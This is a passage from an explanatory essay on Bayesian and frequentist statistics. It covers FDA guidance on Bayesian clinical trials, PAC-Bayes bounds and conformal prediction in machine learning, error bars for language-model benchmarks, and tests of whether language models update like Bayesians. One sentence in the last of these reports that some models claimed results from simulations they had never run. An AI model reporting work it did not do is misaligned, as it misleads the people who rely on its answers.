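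Some recent papers also try to unify the two schools. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) treats a Bayesian analysis as a frequentist one with priors as extra assumptions. In *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026), Sumpter rejects the division altogether and argues that a set of beliefs should be coherent and also answerable to other people and to a shared world. But in *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), Martin complains that talk of unification lets everyone ignore the disagreements.

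Martin himself proposes giving up ordinary probabilities. Suppose a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 gives 7. With a flat prior, the true value is about three times as likely to lie between 7.7 and 20 as between 7.7 and 8. Martin objects that the extra values fit the data worse, so including them shouldn't make the claim more compatible with the data. He rates a claim by its best-fitting value, which is 7.7 for both ranges and has a two-sided p-value of 0.48. Each claim therefore gets an imprecise probability of 0 to 48%. The upper limit comes with a frequentist guarantee that a true claim will get one below 5% at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that the range is often wide.

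Statisticians now agree fairly well about which methods are useful and how to check them, but they still disagree about what the results mean. During the 2025 debate, the statistician Arman Oganisian asked Matloff what to tell a doctor who wants to know the probability that a particular patient will relapse within a year. Matloff would give the percentage of similar people who relapse and add that unknown factors might make this patient different. Oganisian thought this answer was valid but didn't address the doctor's question. Both could calculate 30% from the same records and still disagree about whether it was a probability for that patient.

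## What counts as evidence when a regulator accepts Bayesian trials?

A drug regulator has to judge whether a treatment works, mostly on evidence from the company that wants to sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually asked for frequentist evidence, but it has gradually accepted Bayesian trials too, first for medical devices and later for drugs. Each time, it has had to decide whether a high posterior probability is enough or whether the company must also show that its method would rarely pass a useless product.

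### The usual standard

A company normally assigns patients at random to its new drug or to a placebo, and states its criterion for success in advance. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the convention for frequentist trials. They almost always allow a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, across all primary and secondary outcomes combined. This is half of the familiar 5% because only mistakes in the drug's favour count. Companies also usually enrol enough patients for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for.

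The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. If companies tested 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would pass a single trial, but on average fewer than one would pass two.

A regulator judges application after application, so Neyman's long run is real for it. The 2.5% limit also holds whatever the company believes about its drug, whereas a company free to choose its own prior would have an incentive to choose an optimistic one.

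### Why devices came first

The FDA's device centre began encouraging Bayesian trials in the late 1990s. According to Fienberg, it did so because manufacturers often improve an existing device, so there may already be good data on a version much like the new one.

An early example is the T-Scan 2000, a scanner for women with unclear mammograms, which FDA approved in 1999. The only study of exactly that use covered 74 biopsies in Italy, too few to show that the device worked. The company used a Bayesian model to combine them with data from 504 patients at seven other centres and 657 biopsy cases from Israel. The prior was vague, so the extra evidence came from other patients and not from anyone's opinion.

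FDA's device guidance, finalised in 2010, kept to that pattern. It suggested overseas trials, patient registries, pilot studies and data on very similar products as sources for a prior. Companies were to include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones. FDA warned that a prior based on expert opinion could delay or endanger approval if its own advisers disagreed with the experts. It still wanted to see error rates but was willing to accept a higher false-positive rate when it trusted the earlier data.

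Other parts of the agency were slower to follow. In 2008 the company Vasogen was planning a Bayesian trial of a heart-failure treatment when responsibility for it moved from the device centre to the centre for biological products, which Fienberg describes as far more cautious.

### What borrowing does to the error rate

Suppose that an existing treatment cures 50% of patients and a company wants to show that its new one does better. In its trial, 24 of 40 patients recover. In an earlier trial of the same treatment, 60 of 100 did. If each earlier patient counts for a fraction w of a new one, a uniform starting prior leads to the posterior

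Beta(1 + 24 + 60w, 1 + 16 + 40w)

Ignoring the earlier trial (w = 0) gives Beta(25, 17), and 89.4% of this distribution lies above a recovery rate of 50%. Counting the earlier patients at 30% weight adds 18 recoveries and 12 failures, which raises the figure to 95.2%. Counting them fully raises it to 99.1%.

Suppose the company had agreed to claim success only if this probability exceeded 97.5%. The next table shows how many of the 40 patients would have to recover, and how often the trial would succeed if the true recovery rate were 50% or 60%.

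| Weight on the earlier trial | Probability of beating 50% after 24 recoveries | Recoveries needed | Chance of success if the true rate is 50% | Chance of success if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 27 | 1.9% | 21% |
| 30% | 0.952 | 26 | 4.0% | 32% |
| Full | 0.991 | 22 | 31.8% | 79% |

With full borrowing, a treatment no better than the old one would pass almost a third of the time. The earlier trial alone gives a probability of 97.7%, so the company would meet the criterion before enrolling any new patients. But borrowing also makes it much easier to recognise a treatment that really cures 60% of patients, which matters when there are few patients to recruit.

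### The 2026 draft guidance

FDA published its draft for drugs and biological products on 12 January 2026. In the announcement, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said Bayesian methods would help with the high costs and long timelines of drug development.

Most of the uses FDA describes involve borrowing information. A company may draw on earlier trials of the same drug, add outside patients to a small placebo group, or use results in adults to help judge a drug for children. FDA's reviewers accepted the use of adult results for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, because type 2 diabetes has similar causes in children and adults, although it progresses differently. Other trials share information between related diseases or between subgroups, as Efron and Morris did when they moved each baseball player's average towards the group's. Cancer researchers also use Bayesian methods to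 find the right dose. FDA says companies can consider Bayesian methods in other settings too.

*Justifying the prior.* A company should fix its prior before the trial and explain where it came from. It should look for all relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug doesn't work, and explain any omissions. FDA prefers data on individual patients because reviewers can then check how similar the earlier patients were. It also wants to know the prior's effective sample size, meaning how many patients' worth of information the prior contains. In the example above, this is roughly 30 or 100 patients, depending on the weight.

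A vague prior needs less justification, but FDA's guidance to industry warns that it may amount to an unintended opinion when someone restates the unknown quantity on another scale. Fisher raised the same objection in 1922. FDA also allows sceptical priors, for instance when several similar drugs have failed.

FDA points out that if a company gave adult results full weight in a trial for children, the adult results alone would often meet the success criterion, as the 100 earlier patients do in the example. It therefore often expects companies to discount such data, which means giving them less weight. A fixed weight, such as 30%, is simple, but it stays the same even if the new results are very different from the old ones.

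A *mixture prior* adjusts the weight given to the earlier trial according to how well the new data agree with it. Suppose the company gives a 50% probability to the prior that counts the earlier trial fully and 50% to a uniform prior. If 24 of the 40 new patients recover, the probability of the first prior rises to 82%. If only 12 recover, it falls to 2%, and the analysis practically ignores the earlier trial. The company would need 25 recoveries to pass the 97.5% threshold. The analysis would have a false-positive rate of 7.7% and would detect a true recovery rate of 60% in 44% of trials. The mixture protects against a badly misleading earlier trial, but it can't reliably distinguish recovery rates as close as 50% and 60%.

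*Setting the criterion.* A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

P(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. FDA describes three ways to choose these numbers. A company can set a at zero and adjust c until the false-positive rate is acceptable, typically 2.5%, which FDA calls calibration. If the prior is an accurate summary of existing knowledge, the company and FDA can instead interpret the posterior directly and ask whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough.

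The last way is to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. If the first would be nine times as bad, FDA should approve whenever the probability that the drug works is above 90%. In the example, the treatment would narrowly fail without the earlier trial and pass if the earlier patients were given 30% weight. A serious disease with no other treatment might justify a lower threshold.

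FDA says that calibrating a trial to a limit on its false-positive rate "may be appropriate" when a company uses Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive trial rather than to combine sources of information, and may also be useful when the prior is noninformative. For trials that borrow information from other sources, a company and FDA can agree to skip this calibration. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, call this option a major break with the past. They read the draft as still requiring a limit when the prior is noninformative, which is firmer than FDA's wording.

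Trials without calibration still have operating characteristics, but FDA would have companies calculate them differently. The company simulates many trials, drawing the true effect from a prior each time, and counts how often the trial succeeds and how often a success is correct. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), a post on Frank Harrell's website, says FDA had never before proposed purely Bayesian measures of this kind.

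They can give a very different impression of the same trial. Suppose the company borrows fully and the true recovery rate follows the prior from the earlier trial. About 75% of new trials would succeed, and fewer than 1% of those successes would be for a treatment no better than the old one. This is consistent with the 31.8% in the table, which is how often a treatment no better than the old one would pass.

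The second figure depends heavily on the prior, so the FDA asks companies to repeat the simulation with several other priors, including pessimistic ones. If half of such treatments really cure 50% of patients and half cure 60%, 29% of the successes would be mistakes with full borrowing, compared with 8% without any.

### The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine

The most famous Bayesian trial of recent years didn't need to borrow anything. Polack and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*, reported on more than 43,000 people whom Pfizer and BioNTech had randomly assigned, in equal numbers, to receive a COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo. The analysis concerned θ, the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group. If the vaccine prevents a fraction VE of cases and the groups are the same size, then

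θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE)

An ineffective vaccine gives a θ of 50%, and one that prevents 30% of cases gives 41%. The companies used a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior, which has a mean of 41% and carries about as much information as 1.7 cases. At the final analysis they required a posterior probability above 98.6% that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. They chose this threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate at 2.5% despite earlier looks at the data, so this was a calibrated trial.

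Among people with no sign of previous infection, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, counting from a week after the second dose. If the vaccine had prevented only 30% of cases, about 70 of those 170 would have been in the vaccine group. The estimated efficacy was 95%, with a credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%, and the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30% was above 99.99%. No reasonable prior or frequentist test would have changed the conclusion.

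### Rebyota

Rebyota was a harder case. It is a suspension of gut microbes from donated stool, given as an enema after antibiotics to prevent repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Its maker, Rebiotix, planned two late-stage (phase 3) trials with about 300 patients each. But FDA had decided in 2013 not to enforce some of its rules on similar unapproved treatments, and Rebiotix then had trouble recruiting (FDA, 2022). FDA agreed to a single phase 3 trial that would borrow data from an earlier, smaller phase 2 trial.

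The two trials used the same product in similar patients, so the FDA considered them generally exchangeable. Because they weren't identical, Rebiotix used a hierarchical model, which borrows more information between them when their results are similar. A patient's treatment counted as a success if they went eight weeks without a recurrence.

| Data | Rebyota | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
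| Phase 2 (single dose) | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) | 20 points |
| Phase 3 | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) | 9 points |
| Both, simply added together | 151 of 216 (70%) | 72 of 128 (56%) | 14 points |
| Bayesian model | 71% | 57% | 13 points |

FDA and Rebiotix had set two thresholds for the probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. A probability above 0.975 would count as one successful trial, and a probability above 0.9993 could take the place of two. *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety* (Adewuni and Gao, 2022) explains that these thresholds matched false-positive rates of 2.5% and 0.125% in a trial without borrowed results. The actual rates were probably higher, because the borrowed results favoured the drug.

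The model gave a probability of 0.991, so Rebyota passed the lower threshold and missed the higher one. Without borrowing from phase 2, it would have failed both, because the phase 3 results alone give a probability of about 0.92 with uniform priors. Pooling the two trials without any discount gives about 0.995, which would still have missed the higher threshold. Since 0.991 is close to that, the model borrowed a lot, even though the benefit in phase 3 was less than half as large as in phase 2.

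A high probability of some benefit also didn't guarantee that the benefit was large. Adewuni and Gao estimated a 93% probability that Rebyota raised the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, and a 72% probability that it did so by more than 10 points.

FDA also asked for a change after the trial was over. The two trials had defined their patient groups slightly differently, and reviewers wanted Rebiotix to apply the phase 3 definitions to both. This raised the probability from 0.986 to 0.991. Rebyota passed the same thresholds either way, but advance planning should prevent such late choices.

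FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness. Some worried about how robust the Bayesian result was with so few patients, although members also thought that even a modest benefit could matter to people whom other treatments had failed. FDA approved Rebyota in 2022 even though its evidence fell short of the standard for replacing two trials, and accepted uncontrolled studies as additional support.

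### Bayesian in name only?

Many Bayesians object that a posterior probability loses its purpose if a regulator accepts it only after checking the false-positive rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, says it "does not sound encouraging" that calibration is the first approach on the FDA's list.

Suppose the company in the 40-patient example counts the earlier trial fully but has to calibrate its design to keep the false-positive rate below 2.5%. It must then raise the required probability from 97.5% to about 99.7%, which takes 27 recoveries, the same number it needed when it ignored the earlier trial. It would need 27 whatever weight it gave the earlier trial, because 26 or more recoveries would happen by chance more than 2.5% of the time. The company could still report a higher posterior probability by counting the 100 earlier patients, but they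 would not affect whether it succeeded.

The FDA largely accepts this argument for trials that borrow. It says it is "philosophically inconsistent" to measure borrowing by what would happen if the drug had no effect, when the prior assumes that it has one. It adds that adaptive methods such as the mixture prior borrow less when the new results are poor. Gelman and colleagues agree that the false-positive rate may no longer be meaningful when there is substantial prior information.

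The objection is weaker in trials that don't borrow information. With a vague prior, the Bayesian and frequentist answers are usually close, and calibration mainly corrects for repeated looks at the data, which worry a regulator even if a strict Bayesian would ignore them. The Bayesian calculations are still useful in such a trial, for instance for predicting whether it is worth continuing.

Most Bayesian trials at FDA have used calibration, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) says the same of most successful applications, and says FDA will probably be most willing to relax the limit for rare diseases and for children.

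Relaxing it also has critics. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the biostatistician Scott Evans and his co-authors think wider use of Bayesian methods could make trials less reliable and replicable. Gelman and colleagues, who support the draft, also worry that companies will use favourable priors to slip in optimistic assumptions. They want every company to state its prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result.

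The false-positive rate is still useful to a regulator that sets no fixed limit on it. In the example, the rate would be 31.8% if the earlier trial had been misleading. FDA asks for this information when it tells companies to simulate a conflict between the prior and the new data, including the case where the drug has no effect. A regulator could reasonably accept a rate of 4% or 8% for a rare disease and still refuse 32%.

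### Industry and European regulators

Companies mostly welcomed the draft, but the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, asked FDA to say when it expects calibration and when it is optional, according to *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The American Association for Cancer Research made a similar request (AACR, 2026). The drugmaker EMD Serono suggested that, for trials without calibration, companies should say in advance how often they expect to check the data. Trade groups also feared that the paperwork would discourage Bayesian trials, and they wanted FDA to confirm that the methods aren't only for children and rare diseases.

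The American Academy of Pediatrics was more concerned about which data companies would borrow. It pointed out that adult results may be relevant to a teenager but much less so to a small child, so FDA should not treat children as one group. This is the reference class problem again, and how children are grouped affects how much weight the adult data should get.

FDA marked the draft as not for implementation, and no final version seems to have followed by early December 2026.

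European regulators have committed themselves to less. Since 1998 an international guideline has allowed Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust enough. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acknowledges in its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) that its position on using them for the main evidence is unclear. It asks how to deal with a lack of false-positive control when companies borrow information, and which other error rates might be acceptable instead. It plans to publish a draft answer in September 2027 and a final one in June 2028.

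One difficulty is treating companies equally when they use different methods. In *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, a talk shortly before an EMA workshop in June 2025, van de Ven asked how regulators can make sure that Bayesian and frequentist trials are equally severe tests. He also noted that Bayesian applications take longer to assess and to explain to the clinicians who help judge them.

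## How does machine learning use both traditions?

A machine-learning program learns from examples to predict something, such as whether an email is spam. Its designers want to know how often it will be wrong about new emails, which is a frequentist question about error rates. They may also want to know how sure to be about one email, which is the kind of question Bayesians try to answer. Researchers borrow from both schools, often within the same method.

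### Error rates for the best of many predictors

Suppose engineers test 1,000 spam filters on the same 10,000 emails, and the best one gets 3% of them wrong. It will probably do worse on new emails, because they picked it partly for its luck. Statistical learning theory limits how much worse. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the standard argument:

1. Take one filter, chosen before the test. The probability that its error rate on n emails is lower than its true error rate by more than s is at most e^(−2ns²).
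2. With M filters, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M × e^(−2ns²).
3. Choose a small probability ε that the guarantee will fail, set M × e^(−2ns²) equal to it, and solve for s.

With probability at least 1 − ε, every filter then satisfies

true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(M/ε)/(2n))

If ε is 0.05, the last term is 2.2 percentage points here, so the best filter's true error rate is at most 5.2%. The term would be 1.2 points for a single filter chosen in advance and 2.9 points for a million filters, so choosing among many predictors loosens the bound surprisingly little. Computer scientists call this a PAC bound, because the chosen predictor is *probably approximately correct*.

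This guarantee is frequentist in Neyman's sense. In at least 95% of samples of 10,000 emails, the limit holds for all 1,000 filters. The engineers don't need a model of what emails are like, but the test emails must be independent draws from the same source as the future ones. If spammers change their tactics, the guarantee no longer applies.

The formula gives no useful bound for large neural networks. A neural network calculates its output from its input using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. A network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, could take 2^16,000,000,000 different forms. With a million examples, the last term of the formula is then about 74, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below about 7,400%, and no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. *Prompts Generalize with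 Low Data* (2025) explains that classical bounds are often vacuous for language models because the models have so many weights.

Engineers who only want to know how well a finished network works can test it on 10,000 fresh examples. The network then counts as a single predictor chosen in advance, so the margin is 1.2 percentage points regardless of the network's size. But the test uses up examples that could have gone into training, and it doesn't explain why such flexible networks predict new cases well.

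### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian instead puts a prior on the weights, updates it with the training examples to get a posterior, and averages the predictions of all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability.

For example, suppose only three networks are possible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Shown a photo of a mushroom, they give probabilities of 95%, 90% and 20% that it is poisonous. Someone who used only the most probable network would answer 95%. The Bayesian average is about 79%, which is lower mainly because the third network, which also fits the training data, gives only 20%. For a mushroom more like those in the training data, all three might give similar probabilities.

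Nobody can calculate P(D) exactly for a large network, because even two possible values for each of a million weights would give 2^1,000,000 combinations. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a simple curve fits it badly.

One popular substitute is the *deep ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call this a strong baseline but point out that it matches the posterior only in special cases. It also multiplies the training computation and storage required, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes. Other methods assume that the posterior has a simple shape, such as a bell curve around one trained network.

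Sommer and Rügamer want researchers to go back to sampling from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training, but they report that it now takes about the same time once each chain has a good starting point. On one small problem, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain and took longer.

The results at larger scale are encouraging but mixed. For an image classifier with 11 million weights, sampling gave 91% accuracy, against 90% for an ensemble. The largest model the researchers list is Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, of which they sampled 218 million. Compared with ordinary training, sampling made the model much better at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones (a score of 0.95 instead of 0.80, where guessing gets 0.5) but slightly worse at predicting English text.

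Fisher's question about where the prior comes from is especially hard to answer for neural networks, because nobody has an opinion about the value of one weight among millions. Most researchers give every weight the same bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a prior on the weights matters because of the predictions it makes likely. Sommer and Rügamer defend the usual prior mainly on the grounds that networks using it perform well. The usual prior, like one chosen for its coverage, doesn't express anyone's belief.

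### Priors that nobody has to believe

*PAC-Bayes* bounds give priors a different job. In the bound for 1,000 filters, the engineers accepted a 5% risk that the guarantee would fail, and the argument divided that risk equally among the filters. They could divide it unequally, as long as they do so before the test. If filter h gets a share P(h) of the risk, and the shares add up to 1, its limit becomes

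true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/ε))/(2n))

The shares look like a prior, and researchers call them one. Suppose the engineers give a quarter of the total to a favourite filter and split the rest equally. If the favourite does best on the test, the last term falls from 2.2 points to 1.5. If another filter does best, the term rises by only 0.03 points. The guarantee holds either way. Wilson stresses that the prior doesn't have to include the truth and that the training method doesn't have to use the prior. A bad prior makes the limit loose but not false, so Fisher's objection to made-up priors doesn't apply.

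One useful prior favours networks that fit into a small file. A network whose file is C bits long gets a prior probability of roughly 2^(−C). If engineers can compress the billion-weight network above to 10 kilobytes without losing much accuracy, the margin for a million examples falls from 7,400 percentage points to 17. Engineers often start from a network already trained on other data, so they need to compress only the changes they make to it, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains.

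The full PAC-Bayes theory covers engineers who spread their bets over many predictors. In the version by the French mathematician Olivier Catoni, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states in full, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

average true error − average test error ≤ λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/ε))/λ

π is the prior over predictors, λ is a positive number that the engineers fix in advance, and ρ is any distribution over predictors, which they may choose after seeing the data. They call ρ the posterior, although it doesn't have to come from Bayes' theorem. KL(ρ, π) measures how far ρ is from the prior, and equals the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over predictors h drawn from ρ. Suppose the prior gives the 1,000 filters equal probability, and the engineers use a filter drawn at random from the best 100. KL is then ln 10, or about 2.3.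 With λ = 600, the right-hand side is 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 if they use the single best filter.

The posterior that gives the lowest limit on the true error is proportional to

π(h) × e^(−λ × test error of h)

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, a prior multiplied by a measure of fit. If the engineers measure error by the logarithmic score and set λ equal to n, the measure of fit is exactly the likelihood and the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Someone who cares only about error rates can therefore do the same calculation as a Bayesian. The bound itself needs adapting for the logarithmic score, because that score has no upper limit.

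For years these bounds were vacuous for neural networks too. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with a useful bound in 2017, which they found by searching for the posterior that minimised it. By 2022 researchers could guarantee an error rate no higher than about 41% for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and by 2024 they had bounds for language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that, for a fixed amount of training data, improve as language models get bigger, just as the models' actual performance does.

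The choice of prior still matters. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) shows that the best available guarantee depends entirely on how well predictors drawn from the prior perform. Researchers therefore often use part of the data to find a good prior and the rest to calculate the bound. The resulting bound is valid, but it may show that a network works without explaining why.

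### Ranges with known coverage

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into ranges with a known error rate. Suppose a model predicts food delivery times, and the company wants ranges that contain the actual time for 80% of deliveries.

1. The company takes nine past deliveries that the model did not learn from, and works out how far off each prediction was. Say the errors were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 30 minutes.
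2. It multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth smallest error, 12 minutes.
3. For each new delivery, it adds and subtracts 12 minutes. If the model predicts 40 minutes, the range is 28 to 52.

This works if the ten deliveries are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, so that every order is equally probable. The new delivery's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and in that case it is at most 12 minutes. For 90% coverage, the company would have to use the largest past error, 30 minutes. For 95%, it would need at least 19 past deliveries.

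The argument requires neither a prior nor a good model. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out that a poor model still gets valid coverage, although its ranges will be wide. The company could also apply the procedure to a Bayesian network, and the coverage would still be valid if the prior were badly chosen.

But the 80% is an average over all deliveries. If nine in ten go to the city, the ranges might contain the actual time for 88% of city deliveries and only 8% of rural ones, which still averages 80%. A rural customer who reads "80%" as the probability that their own dinner will arrive within its range would be badly misled. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that in drug discovery, a method can reach its overall target while understating the uncertainty about the most promising compounds.

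The coverage rate is also an average over the sets of past deliveries that the company might have used. About one in 20 sets of nine past deliveries would give ranges that cover fewer than 57% of future deliveries. With sets of 999, about one in 20 would give ranges that cover fewer than 78%.

The company can calibrate rural deliveries separately if it has enough of them. It can't do the same for each customer, because most addresses have little or no history. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that no method for predicting a quantity can guarantee the coverage for every kind of case with ranges of finite length unless it makes further assumptions. The company therefore has to decide which groups matter, much as Venn had to decide which group John Smith belonged to.

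A weaker aim would be 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that 99.5% coverage overall would ensure this. If more than 5% of the ranges failed in such a group, those failures alone would be more than 0.5% of all cases. But the ranges would usually be very wide. The same paper describes a method that achieves 95% coverage for every individual case, but its ranges give the customer no information. With probability 95% it gives a range that includes every possible number, and otherwise it gives an empty one.

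### Error bars for tests of language models

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Good questions on specialised subjects are expensive to write, so many newer benchmarks have fewer than 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, examined how researchers calculate error bars for such tests. If a model gets a share p of N questions right, the usual 95% interval is

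p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has approximately a normal distribution.

Suppose a model passes all 20 questions on a safety test. Its observed failure rate is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the developers had proved that it never fails. Yet a model that fails 10% of the time would pass all 20 questions in 12% of such tests. Other methods avoid this mistake:

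| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each possible failure rate instead of the observed one. With no failures, its upper end is 1.96²/(N + 1.96²), which is 16.1% for N = 20. The Bayesian posterior is proportional to (1 − θ)²⁰, where θ is the failure rate, and 2.5% of it lies above 1 − 0.025^(1/21), which is also 16.1%.

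Many statisticians use 3/n as a quick upper limit on a model's failure rate after n tests without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than about a 5% chance of passing them all. The limit is 1% after 300 passed tests and one in a million after about three million. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

The data put an upper limit on the failure rate but provide very little information about where below that limit it lies, so a single best estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 20 tests with no failures, the posterior mean is 4.5% with a uniform prior and 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior.

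To compare the methods more widely, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of test results. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, evenly spread between 0 and 100%, and for each value generated 200 data sets with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. With three questions, about half of the simulated models get everything right or everything wrong, which produces an interval of zero width that misses the true accuracy. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at every size.

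Bowyer and colleagues judge both kinds of interval by frequentist coverage, as Rubin recommended. Their main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. This guarantees the right average coverage for the Bayesian intervals, but not for the Wilson interval. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the usual intervals did.

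Bowyer and colleagues' stronger argument for Bayesian methods is that these methods are easier to extend. Reading tests, for example, often ask several questions about one passage, so the answers aren't independent. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for this dependence had the right coverage at every size, although the simulated data again came from that same model. They don't object to the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions.

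### Do language models update like Bayesians?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its predictions change as evidence appears in the conversation. Researchers can therefore ask whether those changes follow Bayes' theorem. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this question from whether anyone has calculated a posterior over the model's weights.

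*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether imagining new data changes a model's forecasts on average, which it should not do if the model is Bayesian. For example, after 14 recoveries among 20 patients, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next patient a 15/22 chance of recovering. If they imagine that this patient recovers, their forecast for the one after rises to 16/23, and if not, it falls to 15/23. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 15/22. Falck and colleagues had GPT-4 and several other models of the time generate imaginary data in this way. The forecasts stayed the same on average over short runs but drifted over longer ones, so they concluded that the models were not Bayesian.

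*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger, more capable models updated their beliefs more closely in line with the theorem. Training can also help. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller, whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. After five rounds, eight models chose correctly 37% to 58% of the time, compared with 47% for people and 81% for a program that applied Bayes' theorem exactly.

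Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes, which raised their scores from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the correct answers raised them only to 53–62%. The researchers had expected a result like this, because a model that imitates reasonable guesses can learn to stay uncertain while there is little evidence.

The improvement seems to involve more than imitation. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that they could read approximate probabilities for the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of one of these networks. When they transferred this information into the version trained on correct answers, its recommendations moved part of the way towards the Bayesian program's.

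More recent models can often do the calculation if they reason through it before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and asked models to identify a protein using up to six experiments, given a prior and the probabilities of each experimental result. Without intermediate reasoning, the models' final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below the exact Bayesian posterior. With reasoning, the newer models' posteriors were nearly exact.

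In a harder version with no formula for the answer, models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, usually more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent. When they asked them in one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4, a newer open model. These tests measured whether the forecasts were consistent, not whether they came true. The protein experiments had a single correct posterior because the researchers supplied the prior and the likelihoods, but a model forecasting an election has to supply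 both itself.

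## How have institutions estimated disasters that had never happened?

A forecaster with no past cases has to get the prior and the likelihoods from another source. Military planners, nuclear regulators and climate scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, and people who now estimate the risks of AI have borrowed most of their methods from these fields.

### Bombs that had not gone off

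In February 1958, a few weeks after reports that US Air Force planes had crashed while carrying nuclear weapons, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission issued a joint statement. The newspaper story *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap* quotes them as calling the possibility of an accidental nuclear explosion "so remote as to be negligible". They pointed out that 12 years of transporting weapons had led to a few accidents but no nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were just as calm about a new type of weapon that had its plutonium or uranium sealed inside, whereas earlier weapons kept this material separate until arming.

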